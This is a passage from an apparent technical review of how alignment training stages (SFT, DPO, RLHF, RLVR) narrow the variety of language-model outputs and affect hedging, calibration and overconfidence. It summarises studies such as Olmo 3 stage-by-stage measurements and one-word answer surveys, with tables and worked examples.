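A reward model can also favour noncommittal text more than its human raters do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models favoured vague statements in this way. A balanced answer is not necessarily vague, but a bias of this kind could give it the small advantage it needs.

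### One answer that gathers many

Sorensen and colleagues use the term "Overton pluralism" for a single response that presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuning replaces variety across responses with variety within each response.

Researchers sampled five answers per question from the base Llama 2 7B and from its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat. Some were yes-or-no questions about controversies, and the others were open-ended requests for information and advice. On the controversies, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the tuned one, and the answers became about eleven times as long. GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while the tuned model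 answered "both" much more often and took the same stance more consistently.

Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the tuned model's answers with the base model's to check whether the tuned model had dropped useful material. When a base answer contained something the tuned answer lacked, the base answer was usually unhelpful. Much of the apparent loss of variety therefore came from dropping poor answers or combining several answers into one.

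This pattern is consistent with a collapse onto a balanced peak, but the study does not show that rewards caused it. When Lake and colleagues gave the base model a prompt with instructions and three example answers, without further training, its stances also became more consistent. Some of the change therefore needs neither a reward nor a KL penalty. The instructions asked for detailed, socially responsible answers and allowed the model to decline controversial topics, which may itself encourage caution. The study only covered models with at most 7 billion parameters. If a model has been through both SFT and RLHF, we also cannot tell which stage produced the balance.

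Newer models cover less of the range of opinion than their even-handed style may suggest. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 people in the United States for their views on three questions each, from a set of 60. Participants voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. Participants then rated how well answers from eight models represented their views. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

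The models covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints on average. An answer that satisfied exactly one viewpoint per question would cover 17%, so the models combined views. But when the researchers weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, the average model scored 0.48, less than the 0.52 that an answer satisfying only the largest group would have scored. A compromise can evidently leave even the largest group feeling poorly represented. Models that other raters had judged more politically neutral also tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41), though seven models are too few to establish the pattern.

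### Questions about human rights

Balance is harder to defend on questions that have an agreed answer. Javed and colleagues wrote 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether a given people should have the right to a fair hearing, and asked models each question about 205 national and ethnic groups. They counted an answer as hedging if it included an opposing view, unless it did so only to refute that view. The table gives the percentage of groups for which a model hedged on at least one question.

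| Model | Groups with any hedging |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% |

A group is counted if even one of its 23 answers is hedged, so the 28.6% could correspond to as little as 1.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. All seven models therefore seem to have given definite answers most of the time, as the two-group example predicts where raters agree. No model hedged about slavery or torture. Hedging was most common on the right to take part in elections, and relatively common on property, protest and displacement.

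In four of the seven models, the rate of hedging depended significantly on which group the question named. Adding "Given their history" to the question increased hedging in every model. The models may be responding to signs that a topic is disputed, even when the right itself is not. Javed and colleagues did not test base models, so their results cannot show whether tuning caused the hedging or the models learned it from text about these disputes.

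### Wrong answers without doubt

Tuned models that give balanced answers on matters of opinion often state falsehoods without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each paired with a version that had a crucial detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

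The models expressed no doubt in 75.3% of their wrong answers, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They expressed doubt more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but this was a weak signal. Their wording scored 0.56 on a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% of answers to the complete questions. Yet they expressed doubt in 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The system prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged caveats, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest effort setting.

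Rater preferences offer one explanation. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3 expressed uncertainty more often than certainty before tuning and after SFT, but that the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. The human preference data behind such scores showed a much smaller bias, with expressions of uncertainty appearing in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones.

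A small β can magnify a bias of this size. If annotators choose the plain version of an answer over the doubtful version 54% of the time, the target at β = 0.05 multiplies the plain version's odds by about 25. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews later work in which reward models favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct.

Benchmark scoring also rewards guessing. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Readers then assume the model is confident when it expresses no doubt. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that claimed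 certainty.

### Calibration after tuning

A model can also convey uncertainty through its probabilities. It is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by sampling repeatedly, grouping the answers by meaning and taking the share of the largest group. This share directly measures how spread out the answers are. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated.

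Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its most probable answers. Training should make this easy improvement if the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning makes that prediction harder, and base models that reasoned this way were poorly calibrated.

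Rewarding a model only for right answers can make it overconfident. Suppose that, on questions the model cannot tell apart, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. Forward KL is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, so starting from that model, the RLHF target at β = 0.05 gives the likelier answer a probability of 98.8%. Accuracy rises only from 52% to almost 60%, well below the model's new confidence. This overconfidence comes from the target and doesn't require a mode-seeking fit.

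Rewards are not the only cause. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA after each stage of tuning Olmo2-7B.

| Source of the confidence score | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
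| Agreement in meaning across samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Most of the final calibration error, as measured by token probability, was already present after SFT, which minimises forward KL and uses no reward. The other two measures improved during DPO and RLVR, so whether preference tuning harmed calibration depends on how the model's confidence is measured. Token probability also reflects certainty about wording, which can rise even if certainty about the fact doesn't change.

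Base models are not always a well-calibrated baseline either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematics even before RLVR, which then made the overconfidence worse. A tuned model's certainty can also depend on the question's wording. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rewording a question changed Llama 2 Chat's answers more than its base model's.

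Tan and colleagues found that much of the lost calibration was recoverable. Scoring the tuned model's answers with the base Olmo2 model's token probabilities reduced the calibration error from 0.212 to 0.027. A linear map from the tuned model's internal states to the base model's reduced it almost as much, to 0.031. The tuned model had therefore kept much of the information about which answers were doubtful, even though its probabilities no longer reflected it.

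## How much variety models lose after alignment

The apparent size of the loss depends on how a study scores a set of responses and on whether it compares them with responses from an earlier version of the model, other models or people.

### Scores for a set of responses

If a model writes the three metaphors "Time is a river", "Time is a flowing stream" and "Time is a thief", most readers would count two distinct ideas.

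An n-gram is a run of n words, and the simplest diversity scores divide the number of different n-grams by the total number. For single words, the three metaphors contain 13 words, 7 of them different, so the score is 0.54. Because longer texts repeat more words, the expectation-adjusted version (EAD) divides instead by the number of different n-grams expected in random text of the same length. Both scores count "stream" as much as "thief", although only "thief" adds an idea.

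Embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of response embeddings. If the river and stream metaphors had a similarity of 0.9, and the thief metaphor had a similarity of 0.6 with each, the distance would be 0.3. Paraphrases correctly get a low distance, but the score also depends on topic and format, and it can be low for a statement and its negation.

A natural language inference (NLI) model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. A simple diversity score based on NLI adds one for each contradiction and subtracts one when a sentence follows from another. "The city should ban cars" and "The city should allow cars" contradict each other, so they raise the score. A sentence about a river and one about a thief are compatible, so they leave the score unchanged however different they are.

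The Vendi score converts a table of pairwise similarities into an effective number of different responses. It divides the table by the number of responses, takes the eigenvalues, which sum to one, and raises e to the power of their entropy. The score is 1 for three identical responses and 3 for three with nothing in common. With the similarities above, the metaphors score 1.8. A poor similarity measure makes the score unreliable, and the score can't exceed the number of responses sampled.

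When answers fall into countable categories, entropy can quantify variety without a similarity measure. For example, if a model answers "river" twice and "thief" once, the entropy is 0.92 bits, equivalent to about 1.9 equally likely answers. But using entropy requires deciding which answers count as the same, which is easy for single words and hard for essays. A small sample also misses rare answers.

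None of these scores measures divergence from the target, because they use only the responses and not the target's probabilities. If the target gives two answers 90% and 10%, a policy that gives them 10% and 90% has the same entropy as the target, yet its KL divergence from the target is 1.76. A policy that always gives one answer has zero entropy, but it fits perfectly if the target always gives that answer too. A falling score therefore shows that outputs have narrowed, but not whether training lost some of the target's peaks or matched a narrow target.

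### Tuned models compared with their earlier versions

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 posts and then with RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. The table gives their results for OPT-6.7B, the largest of five OPT models they tested.

| Score | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
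|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen copies of one summary would have an EAD of about 0.06, so the RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time. Its summaries of different posts were as varied as they were before RLHF.

The other results were less uniform. For LLaMA 7B, EAD and embedding distance fell substantially, but the NLI score did not change meaningfully. Early tests on models that follow general instructions showed no meaningful differences either. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the scores work poorly on long outputs, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. The strong evidence therefore comes from a single task with short outputs.

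They also varied β from 0.01 to 1. As β increased, variety within a prompt fell and quality generally got worse. A larger β brings the target closer to the SFT model, which should preserve more variety, so the policy probably did not reach its target. The researchers had frozen the first 80% of each model's layers, which restricts the policies that training can reach, but they did not test whether this affected variety.

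West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models with tuned versions on tasks that call for unpredictable answers. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct, the version tuned by Meta, gave it most of the time. The base models also favoured 7, but much less. West and Potts measured the distance from an even spread with the chi-squared divergence, an f-divergence, and found it roughly ten times as large for the tuned models. The even spread is the ideal for this task, and may differ from the distribution the models were tuned towards.

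When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the tuned models used the numbers much more evenly overall, in some cases more evenly than the base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeated numbers, as the base models' sequences did, but the tuned models' sequences most often contained none.

The models also played two games against a program that had access to their move probabilities and chose the best reply. In the hiding game, the model picked one of seven places and the program searched one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

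| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tulu 3 | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

In these games, predictability directly costs points, so no one can dismiss the base models' advantage as a surplus of bad answers.

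There is less evidence for poetry. West and Potts ran contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three 70B models. The base model wrote the poem judged most original in all four contests, but never the one judged most pleasant. Raters' overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If reward models learn similar preferences, the target itself will give more weight to pleasant, familiar poems.

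### Models compared with people

A tuned model can be less varied than people because tuning narrowed it, or because its base model was already narrower. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) examines both possibilities using five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, with one model in each pair tuned further on human or AI preferences. In four pairs, the other model had already had some fine-tuning, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of preference tuning.

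In an earlier experiment, people picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. Repeating each word separates one person's inconsistency from differences between people. Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 participants per model by placing different text before the question. Their measure of the gap between the two kinds of variation was 15.8 for people, and every model scored far lower. Preference tuning lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average, so most of the shortfall from people on this task existed before preference tuning.

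In a second task, people and language models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of each word. For people, the average was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few of the language models without preference tuning reached these levels, and preference tuning lowered the probability by 0.08 on average.

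Two simulated participants agreed no more often than two people did, but their disagreements were mostly noise and rarely divided them into groups with distinct concepts. A model can therefore give varied answers without representing varied points of view. Putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question increased variety more than describing a person for the model to imitate did.

These models are now old, but Parikh (2026) also found a gap between models and people in a recent survey, *The One-Word Census*. Parikh asked 105 models to answer 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", with one word, eight times per prompt. The survey began in July 2026 with 44 models, and Parikh expanded it by October. It covers GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 2.5 to 3.8 and Grok 4.20 to 4.7, along with Chinese models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and others.

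Parikh compared models' answers in 20 categories with those from a study in which people listed examples of each category, counting only each person's first example. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. Oak made up 95% of the models' trees and 31% of the people's. In the 14 categories with full human data, giving each model one vote, the models had 2.2 effective answers and the people had 8.9. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing several examples. A broader human sample would probably have been more varied.

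### Repetition within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. The average embedding similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but this is not a fair baseline for answers on one topic. At temperature 2, with a sampling rule that excludes very unlikely tokens, 61% of pairs were still above 0.8.

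Answers from some pairs of different models were almost as similar, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page word for word. These figures don't compare models before and after tuning, so they don't show how much of the similarity tuning caused. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the embedding threshold also exaggerates the similarity.

One-word answers avoid the embedding problem because a program can match them exactly. Parikh found that one answer made up at least 80% of responses in 28 of the 96 categories. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. When models gave something other than the most common answer, they often gave the same alternative. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Answers from the 87 models from major labs were at least as concentrated as those from the whole group, so small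 models did not cause the pattern.

Parikh's main score, surprisal, measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with other models' answers. An answer that accounts for half of the other models' answers scores about one bit, and one that accounts for an eighth scores about three. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average (1.00 bits) and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had the highest (5.30). Among newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.35 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98.

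A model can have high surprisal and still repeat its own answers. When asked to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 answered gouda in all eight attempts, which is an unusual choice among models. Surprisal also depends on a model's settings. Turning off step-by-step reasoning in 25 models that allow it raised their average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10.

Later training can also make a model's answers more varied. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but v3-0324 gave the same answer eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, the difference in surprisal between them shrank by about two-thirds, so most of that difference comes from v3.2 spreading its probability more widely.

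### Does the lost variety include good answers?

The main objection to comparing variety before and after alignment is that a base model's variety includes broken code, rambling and wrong answers. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) address this by measuring "effective semantic diversity", which counts differences only between outputs that are good enough.

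Models wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if they always returned the same outputs. The table gives the effect of preference tuning in standard deviations.

| Score | Compared with base | Compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance, all programs | −2.29 | −1.86 |
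| Effective semantic diversity | +1.29 | +0.77 |
| Semantic diversity, valid programs only | Not compared | −1.31 |

Preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among their valid programs, but their effective diversity was higher because many more of their programs were valid. For example, if a base model writes 8 valid programs of 6 different kinds and a tuned model writes 24 valid programs of 10 different kinds, the tuned model gives its user more choice despite the extra duplicates.

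The rise may be partly an artefact of the paper's pairwise formula, which treats a working program and a broken one as different. A set of sixteen copies of one working program and sixteen broken programs would score 0.52 out of 1, despite offering only one usable result. Comparing only valid programs avoids this problem and shows a real loss relative to SFT.

The same pattern held for stories when a judge model scored their quality and similarity. From base to preference-tuned models, effective diversity, which adjusts for quality, rose by 1.53 standard deviations, while diversity without that adjustment fell by 4.58. A tuned model may therefore be the better choice for a user who needs a few usable drafts, but perhaps not for someone looking for a rare good answer.

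Pass@k at large k tests for correct answers that a model rarely gives, because incorrect attempts add nothing to the score, however unusual they are. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* applied it to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after RLVR. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks as k rose to the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the Minerva problems than its trained version.

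A model might reach a correct answer by luck in hundreds of attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 GSM8K problems on fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's coverage of these problems.

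Later replies dispute how general the loss is. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* found the loss in two small models but not in two larger ones. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks and found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of only 0.5 percentage points.

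Cai and colleagues' own method raised it by 9.8 points. The method is meant to address a limitation of GRPO, under which a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those problems and then returned to GRPO.

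The result shows that a training process that includes reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but reinforcement learning may not have found the new solutions on its own, since the teacher supplied examples. The original study had also found that learning from a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning. Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve.

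### Why separately trained models agree

Suppose ten metaphors for time are equally good and each model initially uses all ten equally often. Answers from two models then match 10% of the time. If each model collapses onto one metaphor at random, it always repeats itself, but two models still have only a 10% chance of matching.

Mode-seeking can make models agree more often if their targets have the same largest peak. If every target gives the river 30% and seven other metaphors 10% each, two models that matched the target would choose the same metaphor 16% of the time. If each model could represent only one metaphor, the river would be the best fit under reverse KL, and models that found it would always agree. Mode-seeking can therefore amplify a preference that models share, but the shared preference must have another source. A small β can also increase agreement if the reward models all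 favour the river, because it concentrates the targets themselves on that metaphor.

Shared training data are one likely source. Parikh found that four open base models each already ranked the most popular answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the choice, because the most popular answer was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

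Synthetic data may contribute too. In Olmo's public SFT data, a simulated random-word tool returns "serendipity" more often than any other word, but only 21 times, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Similar rewards could also make different companies' models more alike. If annotators at these companies prefer pleasant poems to original ones, as West and Potts's raters did, the companies' reward models will tend to give high scores to the same poems. Reward models may also miss differences in taste. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each response and found that reward models predicted human ratings less accurately when people's preferences differed.

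Models from the same family also share unusual answers. Parikh found that the closest match to a model's less popular answers came from its own family for 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendency to avoid popular answers. Models in a family often share training data, reward models and methods, so this result can't separate those causes. Separating them would require training several models from scratch while varying the data and the rewards independently, which none of these studies did.

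## At which training stage variety is lost

If the choice of divergence explains the loss of variety, the loss should be concentrated in particular stages of training. SFT minimises forward KL, which is mass-covering, so it should reduce variety only a little, and far less than DPO and reinforcement learning, which people usually describe as reverse-KL methods. This prediction follows from the popular explanation but is cruder than the theory, because DPO's loss is not a reverse KL and many reinforcement learning runs drop the KL penalty. Researchers can test it whenever a developer publishes a model's weights from every stage.

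### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed test so far is the one that Karouzos and colleagues ran in April 2026 on 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. All of them descend from one base model, by three routes:

- Think: SFT on about 2.3 million answers with step-by-step reasoning, written by two other models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1), then DPO, then RLVR without a KL penalty.
- Instruct: SFT on about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, from a wider range of sources that includes three GPT models, then DPO and the same kind of RLVR.
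- RL-Zero: reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from arithmetic and code to news summaries and stories. They removed any reasoning and measured the embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

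| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The prediction fails badly for Think, where nearly all of the loss came during SFT, the supposedly mass-covering stage. It is a little more accurate for Instruct, where DPO and reinforcement learning together removed 28 points, but SFT still removed more.

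The Instruct average also hides a difference between tasks. DPO did most of its damage on summaries, on a test of factual misconceptions and on a task about predicting what code will output. For one set of news summaries, the embedding distance was 0.279 in the base model, 0.223 after SFT and only 0.075 after DPO. On open-ended tasks, most of the loss came earlier. PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, had the following scores:

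| Route | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| Instruct | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |

Both routes ended 78% below the base model, while the RL-Zero models scored between 0.367 and 0.400. These answers may still differ in the positions they take. On PRISM, the final Think model had a contradiction score of 1.04, compared with 1.09 for the base model and 0.95 for Instruct. A score above 1 means that answers contradict one another more than they imply one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different points of view or just inconsistency.

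RL-Zero is weaker evidence than it looks that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety, because it left the model's measured ability close to where it started. The six versions solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On algebra, the version trained on mathematics was right about 49% of the time and the base model 50%. Training that changes a model so little will not narrow its output much either, so we don't know how much variety RL-Zero would have lost if it had reached Think's accuracy.

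Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the KL penalty may help preserve variety. But Think and Instruct also went through reinforcement learning without the penalty, and neither regained much variety. RL-Zero differs from both in that it skipped the two earlier stages.

### Problems with the comparison

The 38% drop in variety for Instruct reflects two rounds of SFT, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT. Variety fell by 62 points in the first round and rose by 24 in the second, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. This is stronger evidence against the simple account, because two rounds of training with the same forward-KL loss moved variety in opposite directions. The data must explain the difference, although we can't say which feature of the data was responsible. The second round had more sources, but it also removed the reasoning and added examples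 of calling software functions.

A low sampling temperature can also make an earlier stage appear responsible for more of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Suppose two one-word answers start out equally likely, SFT makes one of them 4 times as likely as the other, and DPO then makes it 20 times as likely. At a temperature of 1, the chance that two samples differ falls from 50% to 32% after SFT and to 9% after DPO, so SFT accounts for 44% of the fall. At 0.6, the odds become 10 to 1 after SFT and 147 to 1 after DPO, so the chance falls from 50% to 16% and then to 1%, and SFT accounts for 69% of the fall.

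The order of the stages also matters, because a later stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left. DPO hardly affected Think, and the simpler explanation seems to be that Think had little variety left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues argue instead that a collapsed model has only a small implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which makes the updates small. But DPO gives more weight to pairs with a small gap, and every gap is zero at the start of DPO because the policy is still identical to the reference model. Updates could be small if the two responses were nearly the same, because raising the probability of one and lowering the probability of the other would mostly cancel out.

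Reasoning before answering might itself have narrowed Think's answers. To check, the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning, and they report that this recovered no variety. That is roughly right for most tasks, but when the final model summarized Reddit posts, its variety score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323. Summary quality also fell sharply without reasoning, so much of the extra variety may consist of bad summaries.

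### Errors removed and correct answers narrowed

A stage that removes many wrong answers will also reduce measured variety. Karouzos and colleagues estimated the share of the loss that came from narrowing among correct answers on four tasks besides MBPP and IFEval. It was 57% to 64% on three sets of mathematics problems and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On some tasks, much of the 62% that SFT removed from Think could therefore be errors. They could make this estimate only for tasks where a program can check the answer, which excludes stories and contested questions.

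The narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of sampling repeatedly and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but Think had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra, RL-Zero's mathematics version and Think without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time, but RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied. Voting raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7.

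On HumanEval, Think was right more often than Instruct on the first attempt (87.7% vs. 81.2%), but Instruct solved more problems within sixteen attempts (98.2% vs. 95.7%).

### Other pipelines

Other models lost variety at different stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B and measured how unlikely each new response is under a language model given the earlier ones. Variety fell at every step, from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR, and all three preregistered comparisons were statistically significant.

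Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 responses to each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* at temperature 1. The table gives the average embedding similarity between responses to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
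| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after SFT and increases only modestly in the later stages. The prompts with the most uniform responses after SFT mostly remained the most uniform after DPO and RLVR.

But this comparison has no base model, so it cannot show how much SFT contributed. In the Tulu models, DPO removed about a third of the embedding distance that remained after SFT, compared with about 15% in Olmo 3.

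*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) traces the loss of variety on reasoning problems to SFT. During SFT, single-attempt accuracy improved while pass@k fell rapidly, and reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. Work on stories suggests that the loss occurs later in training. Karouzos and colleagues cite one study that found the steepest drop at DPO and another that attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step.

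*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) measured diversity after each training stage in a series of models trained under controlled conditions. It measured the spread of next-token predictions separately from the variety of finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. A model can be uncertain about every word and still repeat the same idea. If a sentence has ten places where the model picks evenly between two synonyms, it has 1,024 versions and 10 bits of entropy, but it expresses one idea. Two studies of the same model could attribute the loss of diversity to different stages because one measured tokens and the other measured ideas.

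### How forward KL narrows a model

Training with forward KL makes a model cover only what the training data contain. If a teacher model completes "Time is a" with "river" 95% of the time and "thief" 5% of the time, the student with the lowest forward KL uses the two words at the same rates, no matter how many other metaphors its base model could produce.

A small number of examples can narrow the model further. Let c be the probability that two answers from the source match. A model that reproduces the frequencies in n examples for a prompt has, on average, a matching probability of

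c + (1 − c)/n.

If a prompt has four equally likely answers, the chance c that two independently drawn answers match is 25%. A model trained on one example answer to that prompt always repeats it. With four examples, two of the model's answers match 44% of the time on average, and with a hundred, 26%. Real models don't learn each prompt separately, so what they learn from similar prompts can make up for seeing only one response to each.

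*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* derives a more general formula for a fitted model's average matching probability, the chance that two of its answers are the same. This equals the source's matching probability plus the variance between training runs, the squared bias, and a term for how the bias lines up with the source's most common answers. Only the last term can be negative, so training on too few examples can leave a model either too narrow or too varied.

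Both happened in its experiments. On one of the opinion surveys, a model started close to the human level of variety, but a little SFT made it much narrower, raising its matching probability to 2.2 times the human level. Beyond about 3,000 examples, it stayed within 10% of the human level, as the other models did. On programming problems, two models initially wrote more varied programs than human programmers, and two wrote less varied ones. SFT on the human programs moved all four towards the human level, appropriately reducing variety in the two that had started above it.

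The paper also proves that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the forward KL. If c is 25% and the forward KL is 0.01, the model's matching probability can't exceed 35%. This bound is useful for a one-word survey answer but not for an essay. With a forward KL of 0.01 per token, a 400-token response has a total of 4, so the bound is 2, but the gap between two probabilities can never be more than 1.

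Those experiments used human answers, whereas Think learned from two other models. At least one of these, DeepSeek-R1, had gone through reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had narrowed the teacher's outputs, SFT would pass that on to the student, and the loss would show up at the SFT stage in a stage-by-stage measurement. A model could therefore lose variety during SFT because of reinforcement learning done on its teacher. The divergence account might still explain some of Think's loss, although nobody has measured how much of that loss was already present in its teachers.

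One possible remedy is to use more teachers. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can preserve more of the breadth of a model's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues also recommend using more teachers, but they note that Think and Instruct ended with similar variety despite their different data. Broader SFT data may therefore only postpone the loss if the later stages stay the same.

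### The text-davinci-002 correction

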